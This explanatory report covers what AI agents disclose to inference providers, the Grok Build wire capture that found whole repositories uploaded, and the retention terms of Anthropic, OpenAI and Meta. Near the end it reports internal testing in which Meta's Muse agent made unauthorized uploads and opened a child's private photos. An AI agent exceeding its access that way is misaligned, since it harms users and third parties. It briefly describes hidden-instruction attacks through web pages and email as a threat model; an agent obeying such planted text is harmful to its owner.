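# What personal agents disclose to model inference providers and how users can verify retention claims

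## What a personal agent sends, to whom, and what "retention" means

A personal agent is software that uses a language model to act for one person across that person's files, applications and accounts. OpenClaw is a well-known example. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a safety analysis of it, describes an assistant that runs on its owner's machine with full system access, communicates with its owner over messaging apps such as Telegram, and connects to email, financial platforms and the local disk. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work similarly on a narrower range of material. Much of what outsiders know about agent traffic comes from coding agents, because their makers have documented them closely and researchers have measured them.

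In most personal agents, the model runs on a company's servers rather than on the user's device. That company, the inference provider, receives whatever text, images and files the agent sends. Even a "local" agent, whose program and memory files sit on the user's disk, can send a tax letter to a data center each time the model processes it. Users therefore need to find out what was sent, who holds a copy and for how long, and which of those answers anyone outside the company can check.

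### The agent loop

Engineers call the program around the model the harness. It gathers material, runs tools and sends requests, and everything inside one request is the context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineering post, describes the cycle of requests and replies. The harness first combines standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a short description of the machine and the user's message, and sends all of it to the provider. The reply contains either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured instruction to run something, such as a shell command. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, adds the output to the end of the context and sends the whole context again. The cycle stops when a reply contains no tool call.

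In Bolin's example, the user asks Codex for a diagram in a README file. The model calls a command that prints the file, and the second request to OpenAI includes the file's text, even though the user never attached it. A bank statement in the same folder could be sent the same way. Codex can ask permission before it runs a command, but it doesn't ask again before adding the command's output to the context.

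Part of each request is unreadable even to the user whose machine sends it. Codex sends the model's earlier reasoning back to OpenAI as an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

### What goes into a request

OpenClaw's *Context*, a page of the program's documentation, defines context as everything the program sends to the model for a run, including the system prompt (the standing instructions), the conversation so far, command output, file text, images, audio and summaries of older conversation. By default, OpenClaw includes up to seven files from the user's workspace, among them one about the user and one about the agent's identity. *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on Apple desktops, reproduces a captured OpenClaw request whose system prompt was more than 33,000 characters long and contained all seven files word for word. Those files were blank templates from a fresh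 installation, but they fill up with daily use because the agent writes what it learns about its owner into files like these.

Claude Code also has a lot in its context before the user types anything. Anthropic's *Context window* lists project instructions, notes the agent saved in earlier sessions, and the names of connected tools. Anthropic also lists the working directory, the operating system version, and the code repository's status and recent commits. Even a directory path can reveal personal information, as in Bolin's sample request, where it contains his username.

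An agent that operates a desktop or browser sends screenshots to the model, which needs an image of the screen to choose the next click. Agents send email as tool output, as they do with any other file.

Credentials mostly enter the context by accident. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026), a paper on a tool that replaces private values before they reach the provider, describes a debugging command that listed running processes and printed a cloud service key from one program's command line. The key stayed in the context for later turns. It is hard to say how common this is across users, but *Soei* (2026) reports on five months of a single developer's agent logs, in which strings that looked like credentials appeared in 16 of 45 sessions and 1,326 separate records. Only 44 of those records were the developer's own prompts. The rest were the agent's messages and the arguments it passed to tools,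 which suggests that the model had already received the strings and was repeating them. Many of the matches may not be real credentials, and the high-confidence matches contained five distinct tokens.

An agent with access to the whole disk can read the secrets stored in configuration files. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public GitHub repositories that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools), of which 2,117 were valid. The survey covered only secrets that people had published, but such an agent can also read unpublished ones.

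### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. A user asks an agent to find a letter from the tax office and answer the accountant's question about it. The task takes eight requests. The first contains 20,000 tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about four characters in English), and each later request is 3,000 tokens longer than the one before. The starting figure is realistic because the system prompt and tool definitions alone come to about 17,600 tokens in OpenClaw's sample readout.

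| Request | New material in the context | Tokens in the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, tool definitions, memory files, the user's task | 20,000 |
| 2 | List of files in the documents folder | 23,000 |
| 3 | Text of the tax letter | 26,000 |
| 4 | Search results from the mailbox | 29,000 |
| 5 | The accountant's email thread | 32,000 |
| 6 | Last year's tax return | 35,000 |
| 7 | The saved draft of the reply | 38,000 |
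| 8 | Confirmation that the reply went out | 41,000 |

The agent sends 244,000 tokens in total, of which 41,000 are distinct. It sends the tax letter six times, in requests 3 to 8. If the first of *n* requests has *a* tokens and each later one is *d* tokens longer than the last, the total is *na* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens, of which only *a* + (*n* − 1)*d* are distinct. Doubling the task to 16 requests would raise the total to 680,000 tokens and the distinct content to 65,000. Bolin concedes that the amount of data his own product sends over a conversation grows with the square of the conversation's length.

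Sending the letter repeatedly creates more records that may contain it, though it reveals no more of the letter than sending it once. A provider that logs whole requests would hold six copies under six timestamps.

Some interfaces keep the conversation on the server so that the agent doesn't have to resend it. Most of Codex's traffic had moved to such an interface by April 2026, according to *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026). The agent sends only new material, and OpenAI's server holds the earlier inputs, outputs and tool definitions in memory while the connection lasts. xAI's *WebSocket Mode* describes the same arrangement. With Anthropic's API, the agent resends the full history by default, but *Using the Messages API* also describes "message threads", a beta feature that keeps the conversation on the server and deletes it within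 an hour of its last use.

Over such a connection, the tax task would transmit at most about 41,000 tokens. The model still works from the same context, so the reduced traffic does not mean that less is disclosed. OpenAI and Anthropic also differ on whether holding a conversation in memory is compatible with zero data retention, a contractual setting under which a provider agrees not to keep prompts and outputs after processing, with exceptions. OpenAI's *WebSocket mode* describes its version as compatible. Anthropic also holds its threads in memory, encrypted and never written to durable storage, but its *API and data retention* lists them as ineligible for its own zero-retention arrangement.

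### How real sessions compare

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions of Claude Code and Codex from 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. In TraceLab, a "request" is one task from the user, and a "step" is one call to the model, which the tax example calls a request.

The average session had 9.2 tasks, about 83 model calls and 101 tool calls. A few very long sessions raise these averages. The median session had one task and 25 tool calls, while the longest one per cent had more than 1,400. The average task took 8.8 model calls, close to the eight requests in the example, although the median task needed only two tool calls.

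The ratio of old material to new is higher than in the example. In the median model call, the provider reused about 119,000 tokens of earlier context and took in 875 new ones. Across the whole collection, the models processed 54.9 billion input tokens. Excluding the opening call of each session, new user messages and tool results made up about 430 million of these, or less than one per cent. The counts measure what the models processed, which may be more than what was sent, because some Codex traffic may have used connections that did not resend earlier context. The sample consists of the researchers' own coding work, so the figures could be quite different for an agent that handles mail and bank pages.

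Harnesses have ways of shrinking the context, but these are not privacy features. When a session nears the model's limit, the harness replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. Claude Code then rereads up to five recently modified files and sends the smaller ones again. Claude Code can also give a large reading job to a subagent, a helper with a separate context. This keeps the files out of the main conversation, but the subagent's model calls still send them to the provider.

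TraceLab also gives rare outside evidence of how long a provider keeps data. To save computation, providers store a processed form of the context, called the prefix cache, and report in each reply how many tokens came from it. Zhu and colleagues found that reuse began to fail after pauses of five minutes and almost always failed after an hour. A failed reuse shows that the provider recomputed the context, but the stored form may still exist. OpenAI's developer interface page, *Your data*, allows encrypted cache data to stay on the machines for up to 24 hours.

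The study's data came from the developers' own disks. Claude Code and Codex both log every session by default, including the text of messages, tool calls and tool results. For most users, this log is the easiest record of what the model received, but it is also a sensitive file. OpenClaw has a command that breaks down the current context by size but does not print the full text.

### Who may hold a copy

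The harness maker's program assembles every request and can also send data independently. Sometimes the harness maker is also the inference provider, as OpenAI is with Codex, but OpenClaw can run on models from several companies. Copies of the data can be kept long after the task ends. For example, when a session runs on a user's own machine, Anthropic stores the transcript for six years by default if the organization's records are accessible through Anthropic's Compliance API.

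Between the agent and the provider there may be a router, a service that puts many models behind one address. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists the usual reasons for adding one: managing keys, cutting cost, and switching to another model when the first fails. It also cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found malicious routers that can steal secrets. An honest router has access to the same data. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that the whole exchange is in plain text inside the router while each request passes through, and that the agent cannot tell whether the answer it receives is the provider's own. Because the agent resends earlier material with each request, if a router moves the tax task to a second provider at request 7, that provider receives the letter, the emails and last year's return along with the draft.

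The cloud host may be a different company from the model's developer, and users cannot tell from the model's name which of them handles the data. Anthropic lists six routes to Claude. On four, Anthropic is the data processor, the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf. On Amazon Bedrock and one of the two Google Cloud offerings, the cloud company is the data processor, and Anthropic refers customers to that company's documentation. The names of the two Google offerings differ only in the words in brackets, "Anthropic managed" and "Google managed".

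Tool servers receive whatever the agent passes to them, such as a search phrase, a web address, or a whole document to convert. OpenAI treats MCP servers as third parties with their own retention policies, and Anthropic excludes outside tools from its zero-retention arrangement. A user can therefore have strong retention terms with the model company but no terms with a calendar plug-in that received the same appointment.

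### Four questions about each copy

Privacy policies tend to mix four questions that a user needs to ask separately about every company in this chain: what the agent sends to the company, what the company stores, who may read the stored copy, and whether the company may train models on the content.

A screenshot can be stored in the customer's environment and still be sent to the inference provider. Anthropic describes its computer-use tool as one where the customer's own environment, not Anthropic, captures and stores the images. But the harness must send a screenshot to the model before the model can act on it.

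Retention means keeping prompts, outputs or other content after the provider has answered the request. OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of retained data. Abuse-monitoring logs contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers, and the company keeps them to detect misuse. It keeps them for up to 30 days by default, or longer where the law or a need to prevent harm requires it. Application state is content that a feature must store to work, such as a saved conversation or an uploaded file, and much of it stays until the customer deletes it. The two have separate retention periods, so a promise about one does not cover the other.

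A provider can store content without letting its staff read it. OpenAI has one arrangement in which it keeps customer content in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. In another, it also has a copy, and staff may review content that its classifiers flag.

Training use means using customer content to improve models, and it needs separate permission. OpenAI has not trained on data from its developer interface since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic makes a similar commitment about the data it retains from its own developer interface. A provider can say "We do not train on your data" and still keep the data indefinitely. OpenAI's table of retention periods, for example, lists saved conversations as not used for training but kept until someone deletes them. These terms apply to developers and businesses. Xia and Park note that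 consumer services may train on what users send unless the users opt out.

Four kinds of evidence bear on these questions. A contract sets out what the provider has promised to do and may give the user a remedy for a breach, if the user learns of it. An audit report records what an outside examiner found in the provider's controls, usually over a period that has already ended. A wire capture records, on the user's own machine, the decrypted traffic a program sends. Outsiders used this method to learn what the coding agent Grok Build uploaded, but it can't show what happens to data on the provider's servers. Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software a remote machine has loaded. Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses it so that a device can check a server before sending it anything.

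## Grok Build: a wire capture of what a coding agent uploaded

Grok Build is a coding agent from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI is now part of SpaceX and also uses the names SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI. Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July 2026, a researcher who publishes as cereblab reported in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (2026) that the program was uploading whole code repositories to the company, including files the model had never opened. cereblab recorded the uploads as they were sent and published the method so others could repeat it.

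### How to record what a program sends

Grok Build encrypts its traffic, so an ordinary network monitor shows where the data goes and how much there is, but not what it contains. To read the contents, cereblab used mitmproxy, a free tool that sits between a program and the internet, decrypts and records each message, and encrypts it again for the real server. This works only if the program accepts mitmproxy's security certificate in place of xAI's. Grok Build accepted it after cereblab set the Mac to trust it. The method can't read traffic from programs that accept only their maker's own certificate. Many companies run such proxies on their own networks, and xAI's guide for business customers, *Enterprise Deployments*, explains how to install a proxy's certificate.

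The test used version 0.2.93 of Grok Build and an ordinary consumer account. The proxy logged the address, size and server reply code for each request, and saved the contents of requests to xAI.

cereblab also planted canaries, which are unique fake values, in the test files. If one of them turned up in the recorded traffic, it could have come from only one file. A file named .env, which developers commonly use for passwords and keys, held a made-up API key and a made-up database password. For the most important runs, the prompt told the agent to reply "OK" and not to read or open any files. That task requires no file contents at all, so any that left the machine had left for some other reason.

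### The files the model read

When cereblab asked Grok Build to read the test files, it sent their contents to xAI in the model request, as other agents do. One recorded request of 48,070 bytes contained the full .env file, with both fake secrets unmasked.

Grok Build also included the same secrets in an archive of the session, which it prepared for upload to a separate storage address. cereblab copied the archive from the program's upload folder before it disappeared and found the canaries inside, including a password the model had read only once.

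cereblab is careful about what this shows. The fake secrets did not have the format of real keys, so the test does not rule out a filter that recognizes real ones. Some of the commentary was looser. Gergely, in *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, describes the .env files as sent unencrypted, but they traveled over an encrypted connection, which is why cereblab needed the proxy. Grok Build did not redact them, and whether xAI encrypted its stored copies is unknown.

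With the "OK" prompt, the model requests contained no trace of the file the agent had been told to leave alone. The upload came from the harness, which a user's prompt to the model does not control. *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026) rightly points out that the capture doesn't show a model disobeying its user, although many people retold the story that way.

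### The repository upload

A git repository holds a project's current files and the earlier versions its developers have saved. Git can pack all of this into one file called a bundle. When cereblab gave the "OK" prompt in a real project, Grok Build sent a bundle to the storage address in a request of 152,102 bytes, and the server returned a success code. cereblab extracted the bundle from the recorded request and unpacked it with git's clone command. It contained four saved versions of the project and 47 files, including the one the agent had been told not to open, with its canary intact. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

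To see whether this also happened with large projects, cereblab filled a repository with about 12 GB of random data, which compression cannot shrink, and recorded another session.

| Destination | Content requests | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | 196,705 bytes (192 KB) |
| Storage, large chunks only | 73 | 5,476,083,317 bytes (5.10 GiB) |

The recorded upload of 5.10 GiB was about 27,800 times the size of the 192 KB of model requests. (Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* gives 26,000, the ratio of the rounded figures.) The model could not have read 5 GiB of files through 192 KB of requests. cereblab stopped recording while the upload was still running, so the test shows that at least 5.10 GiB left the machine but doesn't show whether the rest of the 12 GB did.

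During the session, the account reached its free usage limit and xAI's server began refusing model requests, but it kept accepting uploads of the repository. At or after the first refusal that cited too many requests, 76 storage requests succeeded, so the upload did not depend on the model responding.

cereblab also watched uploads from repositories of 64 MB, 600 MB and 3 GB, and the volume grew with the size of the repository. The logs of those runs no longer exist, so the 12 GB log is the one that others can examine.

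It is less clear whether Grok Build uploaded files outside a repository's saved history. cereblab did not test files that developers tell git to ignore, which commonly include .env. The Hacker News reports that the bundle left out an ignored file that nobody had ever committed, which follows from how git makes bundles. But a developer with the username wetlink, commenting on cereblab's report, found 339 log entries for queued archives on a second machine. In one session, the "repository" was the user's entire home directory. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes another user who reported seeing SSH keys, a password manager's database, photos and videos being uploaded. Few people keep their home directory in git, so if these accounts are right, Grok Build could also pack ordinary folders. The case would then be much more relevant to people who have no code to protect.

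These accounts are weaker evidence than the capture because a log entry for a queued file does not prove that the file was uploaded. In an early draft, cereblab made a similar mistake by treating an emptied upload folder as proof of an upload, but the program also empties that folder when it gives up on a file.

cereblab also made an early error in the opposite direction. A monitor attached to the Grok Build process showed less than 1 MB of traffic, so cereblab concluded that the large uploads were failing. The monitor could not count data sent by a separate upload process or straight to Google's servers. cereblab withdrew the claim after the proxy recorded the uploads succeeding. Anyone who checks an agent by watching a single process could make the same error.

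### Settings that did not stop the upload, and some that did

xAI's consumer accounts have a setting called "Improve the model". cereblab turned it off and ran the test again, and Grok Build uploaded the whole repository as before. The settings that xAI's server sent to the program still included the line `trace_upload_enabled: true`. The toggle controls only training use, so a user could refuse training and still have a full copy of a project on xAI's servers.

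Other switches did work in wetlink's tests. The line `disable_codebase_upload = true` in Grok Build's configuration file stopped the repository upload even when other settings were meant to force it on, and two further lines stopped the session archive. wetlink first reported that those two lines did nothing, then found that leftover settings on the test machine had been overriding them.

xAI later said that users had always been able to disable uploads and that the program had respected their choice. wetlink's results give that claim some support, at least for version 0.2.93. But a user has to know about an upload to look for the switch. cereblab found no description of it in the installation and quickstart material, although the researcher did not search all of xAI's documentation. In June, *Enterprise Deployments* set out the six stages that a session's data passes through, and none of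 them was a repository upload. Google's storage address appeared only as a backup source for downloading the program. Both descriptions were essentially the same in the version of xAI's *Enterprise Deployments* dated 10 August, a month after the incident.

After the report came out, xAI directed consumers to a command, `/privacy`, which it said would turn off retention and delete data already synced. cereblab tested the command with the proxy and found that it controls what xAI keeps, not what the program sends. That is much harder for users to check, because they can see in the traffic whether files are being uploaded, but the traffic can look the same whether or not xAI discards the files afterward. CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026), a Chinese trade report, also includes cereblab's complaint that `/privacy` had not stopped the uploads. A global switch on xAI's servers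 had stopped them for all users, whether or not they had opted out.

### Claude Code, Codex and Gemini

cereblab ran a comparison with three other coding agents, which The Hacker News summarizes. Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle. Google's Gemini CLI sent none in an idle test, but its run on a realistic task hit a usage quota before it finished, which left the question open for Gemini doing actual work.

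The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, repeated the exercise in October 2026 with newer versions. It ran Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI three times each, with canaries in four places, and found no canary or sign of a git bundle in any request. Apart from requests to models, the only large upload was about 400 KB of usage metrics from Codex, which contained metric names but no file contents. The site limits its claim to the one prompt, one machine and default settings it tested. It names an Anthropic model as the judge for the article, so a repeat run by humans would be welcome, especially for Claude Code.

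A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than a recovered file. Git compresses the files inside a bundle, so a plain-text search for a canary can miss one inside a bundle. The Stochastic Parrot therefore also searched for the marker that identifies a bundle. Neither search would find a file that a program had encrypted or compressed in another format before sending. The results are still good evidence that Grok Build's behavior was not standard practice, and nobody has reported a comparable upload from the other three. The results do not establish Gergely's broader statement that the major competitors have never violated users' trust in this way.

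### xAI's response

News reports give different dates for cereblab's publication, which affects how quickly xAI appears to have reacted. Hyrax's *Grok Build CLI Uploaded Your Entire Git Repo to xAI* (2026), a vendor's blog post, gives Friday 10 July. The Stack's *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users* gives Saturday. The Register, as quoted in Slashdot's *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week*, says the findings first became public on Sunday, and a Verge article, *SpaceXAI’s Grok programming tool was uploading its users’ entire codebase*, says Monday. Monday is very unlikely, because xAI says it turned off default retention on Sunday 12 July in response to feedback. Axios also dates the report to the weekend. Most likely, cereblab published on Saturday 11 July and the report spread on Sunday.

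The uploads had stopped by Monday 13 July, when cereblab ran the same copy of version 0.2.93 six more times and recorded no storage requests. xAI's server was now sending `disable_codebase_upload: true` and `trace_upload_enabled: false`, and another developer, Peter Dedene, saw the first of these on his own account. xAI had switched off the uploads from its server without issuing an update. It could presumably switch them on again the same way, since an analysis of the later version 0.2.99 found the upload code still in the program. A capture that shows no uploads is therefore evidence only about the day of the test. Someone who first tested Grok Build on 14 July would have seen no uploads, even if the program had uploaded their repository a week earlier.

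xAI made its first statements on X and issued no security advisory. It said that it had never kept code or session data from teams with zero data retention, and that use through an API key followed the same setting. Everyone else could run `/privacy`. Musk promised that all user data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted." In another post he asked users to let the company keep some data, because it helped with debugging. That is the nearest thing to an explanation that xAI has given, and it doesn't account for uploading a project's full history.

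In a further statement on 15 July, xAI said that during the early beta, retention had been on by default for users without zero data retention. The company said it had now turned that default off for everyone and was deleting the coding data it had kept. It also claimed that Grok Build now went further than other major coding products in protecting privacy.

On the same day, xAI published the program's source code. Musk had committed to the release a few hours after Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, drew attention to the uploads on X. SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026) presents the release as a way for users to see exactly how the program works and does not mention the uploads. Willison counted 844,530 lines of Rust code. xAI published them as a single commit, so the repository does not show when the upload was added or how it changed. He found apparently disabled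 remnants of the code for uploading to Google's storage, and one upload function that now only returns an error. The Stochastic Parrot searched a copy in October and found no mention of git bundles or the `disable_codebase_upload` switch.

Published code lets outsiders look for an upload before it happens, which a wire capture can't do. But a user who installs xAI's ready-made program has to trust that it matches the published code, and wetlink warns that automatic updates can change what the settings do. Users can avoid this problem by compiling the program themselves, and xAI says they can also connect it to a model on their own hardware. Neither option lets users inspect xAI's servers. Musk promised that outside reviewers would be able to confirm that the code running was the published code, but he was talking about the social network X.

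Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), a log of changes to xAI's documentation, shows that the company later added a section on Grok Build's retention to its security page, on 28 July. As of 10 October, SpaceXSI's *Security* describes how users without zero data retention can turn off code retention with `/privacy` or in the settings menu. It also describes a screen that requests permission to keep data for improving the product and the model. Every reply from xAI's API indicates whether zero data retention is active, so developers can easily confirm which setting applies to an account. However, this is the company's own report, not evidence of what the server did with the request.

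### What became of the copies

cereblab describes the capture as proof of transmission, acceptance and storage. The first two are solid, because the proxy recorded both the data and the server's replies. The evidence for storage is more indirect. The requests went to an address with "storage" in its name, and both the program and a file it had prepared for upload named a Google storage location called `grok-code-session-traces`. A server can still accept a file and discard it a second later. What settles the matter is xAI's own admission that it had retained coding data and needed to delete it.

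It is still unknown how long xAI kept the repositories, how many users were affected and whether any employee opened the files. Cereblab found no proof that xAI trained models on the repositories. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), last updated on 12 August, lists user interactions among the training data, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. It names data from Cursor, another coding tool owned by SpaceX, but not Grok Build. Its categories are too broad to show whether the training data included the repositories.

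No outside party has publicly confirmed that xAI deleted the data. cereblab's 14 July update describes the deletion as not yet confirmed complete, and CBINEWS reported a day later that nobody could verify it independently. Axios noted that it was unclear how customers could ever do so. xAI's 15 July statement was inconsistent, referring to "all retained data deleted" and then describing the deletion as still under way. The October security page doesn't mention the deletion. An examiner would need access to xAI's storage, its backups and any copies made by employees or other systems to verify it.

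Users can still look for signs that their own files were uploaded in the log that Grok Build kept on their disk. Two users told The Stack that their logs appeared to show uploads of private repositories. The Hacker News advises anyone who ran the program to replace every password or key it could have sent, including those deleted from the current files, because the uploaded history still contained them.

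## Claude, dots and Muse: the terms for individual subscribers

A personal subscription usually has one main privacy setting, which controls whether the company can train on the user's data. In xAI's Grok Build, this setting did not change what the program uploaded. Anthropic's setting also affects how long the company keeps a subscriber's data, though Anthropic keeps some records either way. OpenAI and Meta now also offer agents that run on a cloud computer, where mail, files and open logins can remain between tasks. Businesses that buy the same models get separate terms, generally with training off by default.

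### Anthropic's change of terms in 2025

Until 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default. In an older version of its *Privacy Policy*, the company promised not to use people's prompts or Claude's answers for training unless the conversation was flagged for safety review, the user had reported the material, or the user had opted in. According to *Opt-out required*, a heise online report on the change, this policy had set Anthropic apart from its competitors.

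In August 2025 Anthropic announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that people on the Free, Pro and Max plans had to decide whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Existing users saw the question in a pop-up and could keep using Claude without answering until 8 October. The change covered Claude Code when someone used it through a personal account. It applied to new chats, and to old ones once the user added a message.

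A user's answer also determined how long Anthropic would keep their data. If they agreed to training, Anthropic would keep it for five years. Otherwise, the existing 30-day period would still apply.

The terms have changed since then. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the five-year period applies to de-identified data in the company's training pipelines. When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from the user's history immediately and from Anthropic's back-end storage within 30 days. If automated systems flag a chat as breaking the usage rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. It keeps feedback for five years. It also reserves the right to keep any chat longer where the law, a dispute or the enforcement of its rules requires it.

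The retention period for people who refuse training is harder to establish. In October 2025, Anthropic stated on the same page that it would keep their chats for up to 30 days. By July 2026, it had removed that sentence and the page had no figure for these users. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation still listed 30 days in May 2026. The only 30-day period left on the general page starts when the user deletes a chat, so a chat that nobody deletes may well stay on Anthropic's servers indefinitely. Anthropic's general rule is to keep personal data for as long as "reasonably necessary", which gives users no specific date to check.

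Anthropic still keeps some data when users refuse training. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that consumer plans were unaffected when the company made 30-day retention compulsory for its most powerful models in June 2026, because it already kept those plans' inputs and outputs for safety purposes.

Users can change their answer at any time. If they opt out, Anthropic will stop using both their old and new chats in later training, but this doesn't affect models already trained or training runs already in progress. Deleting a chat doesn't affect those models or runs either. Anthropic doesn't state whether deletion removes the de-identified copy in the training pipeline or only stops the company from using it.

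### What the Claude setting covers

The August 2026 version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists as training data the entire conversation, any content in it, and data from Claude for Chrome, which works in the user's browser. It excludes raw content from MCP servers and from connectors, which let Claude read services such as Google Drive. But if someone copies connector content directly into the conversation, Anthropic may use it.

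Whether the training setting covers a document can therefore depend on how the document reached Claude. If Claude fetches the accountant's email from the tax example through a mail connector, Anthropic excludes the raw email. If Claude for Chrome reads it in a webmail tab, the setting appears to cover it. The setting probably also covers a tax letter that Claude Code opens from a local folder, since the letter becomes part of a coding session without passing through a connector. Anthropic doesn't explain how it treats a reply in which Claude quotes or summarizes an email from a connector, although the reply is part of the conversation.

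The privacy policy is worded more broadly than the help page. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, compared the policy's January and July 2026 versions. Under the July version, whatever Claude retrieves from a connected service becomes part of the user's "Inputs", which Anthropic may train on unless the user opts out. On that wording alone, Anthropic could train on the fetched email. The narrower promise is in the help page, which the company can edit more easily than its policy.

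A third Anthropic page, the terms for people who use connectors, describes consumer training as requiring "explicit opt-in", while the policy permits training until the user opts out. Both descriptions could be fair if every user has had to choose whether to allow training, as existing users did in 2025. But someone who reads only the connector page might see no reason to check the setting. The setting in a user's account is better evidence of what they have agreed to than any of these documents.

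After a user opts out of training, Anthropic can still train on conversations flagged for safety review and on feedback. It uses flagged conversations for safety research and to improve its detection of harmful content. It first separates them from the user's ID, but it may link them back to enforce its rules. If a user clicks thumbs-down on an answer about a tax return, for example, Anthropic keeps the whole related conversation, except raw connector content, for up to five years.

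Anthropic logs what Claude requests from a connector and what comes back. When a user disconnects a service, Anthropic deletes the access token, which stops Claude from reading anything more, but it doesn't promise to delete anything else. An email that Claude has already fetched stays in the conversation, which the user has to delete separately. Some connections give Claude continuing access until the user turns them off, so unused ones are worth removing even if that deletes no existing data.

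### OpenAI's dots

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026 and describes them in *Introducing dots* as always-on agents. Each one has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), an article from a small security site, explains that the browser runs on OpenAI's machines. On 2 December, OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers and let the agents sign in to websites with saved logins.

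Users can record less of an agent's traffic when the provider hosts the agent. cereblab could record Grok Build's uploads because the program ran on cereblab's own Mac. A dot opens websites from a computer that OpenAI controls, so that traffic never passes through the user's machine. A proxy on the user's laptop would record only the exchange between the ChatGPT app and OpenAI.

A dot asks for approval once to sign in to a website. After the user checks the address and agrees, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. OpenAI says that the model doesn't see passwords supplied by the password manager 1Password, but the dot can still read the pages it opens after signing in. OpenAI acknowledges that its defenses against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk without removing it, which is a reason not to leave a dot signed in to a bank.

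OpenAI trains on chats from personal plans by default. The switch is called "Improve the model for everyone" and is under Data controls, according to *Is ChatGPT Safe?* (Carter, 2026), a consumer guide based on OpenAI's policy of 10 September. Xcelcor tells users to check this setting before they give a dot a login, because it controls whether the dot's work trains OpenAI's models. In August, OpenAI said the setting applies to "eligible conversation content" and that restrictions on some apps and connected sources can exclude their content. As with Claude, a user who leaves the switch on therefore can't tell from it whether a particular email is used for training.

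Deleting the tax letter from ChatGPT takes several steps. The user would first delete the chat, which OpenAI removes within 30 days, with legal and safety exceptions. If the user had uploaded the letter as a file, it would remain in a separate Library, where ChatGPT automatically saves uploaded and generated files, according to Blanco (2026) in *Cómo eliminar archivos de ChatGPT Library paso a paso*, a Spanish-language guide. The user has to delete the file there too, and OpenAI schedules its final removal for 30 days later. ChatGPT may also have recorded something about the letter in its memory. Rojas (2026), in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, reports from OpenAI's help pages that deleting a conversation doesn't erase the memory built from it, and that a memory summary can last another 30 days. If a dot had signed in to the tax office's website, the user would also need to end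 that session.

These periods are for ordinary ChatGPT content, and OpenAI has treated an agent differently before. It could keep deleted chats and screenshots from Operator, an earlier agent that used a web browser, for up to 90 days, compared with 30 days for deleted ChatGPT conversations. Its reason, according to AIChief's *OpenAI's Operator Retains Deleted Data for Up to 90 Days*, was that it needed the time to look for misuse of a new technology. The 30-day period for chats may therefore not apply to screenshots or working files on a dot's computer.

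### Meta's Muse

Meta launched its own hosted agent, Muse, three weeks before dots launched. Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta, describes how it works in the engineering post *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026). Each user gets a dedicated virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own browser and storage. The machine stores the user's files and the data and credentials for every connected service, and the phone and web apps connect directly to it. Meta supplies connectors for email, cars, homes, Instagram and Facebook, and Muse can write its own for other services.

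Much of the design assumes that an attacker may already have taken over the agent, for example through a malicious email. The harness runs in an isolated part of the machine and never handles real credentials. A component called Sentinel, which the agent can't override, controls all contact with the outside world, and separate classifiers inspect the model's inputs and outputs. Meta offers up to $300,000 for reports of serious flaws. These are sensible defenses against outsiders, but separating programs on a machine doesn't by itself keep data from whoever operates the machine.

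Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse AI Agent Raises Privacy Concerns at Launch*, reports that Muse launched without its strongest privacy protection, a "Confidential VM" that Meta scheduled for later in 2026. A confidential virtual machine runs in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor meant to keep data from the machine's operator. Chen also reports that internal testing found unauthorized uploads and a case in which Muse opened a child's private iCloud photos. The article is brief and comes from a minor news site, so these details need better confirmation, although Sheasha concedes that letting the agent run unattended on employees' accounts "didn't always work out as planned".

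Sheasha calls the virtual machine the "system of record" and writes that Muse sends "limited data" out of it when needed for inference and telemetry (reports on how the software is performing). Inference is a large exception, because the model must receive whatever it works on. In the tax example, the letter could remain stored on the user's virtual machine, as promised, while Muse sent it to Meta's model six times.

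Muse also creates new information about people. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) draws on internal instructions that direct the agent to build continuously updated profiles of its users and their contacts, and to share anonymized insights across the Muse system. That sharing would be another flow of data off the user's machine, unless Meta counts it as telemetry. Some of the contacts don't use Muse, a concern that Krištopaitytė also raises in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (2026). An accountant who writes to a Muse user has no Muse settings to change and may not know that a profile exists.

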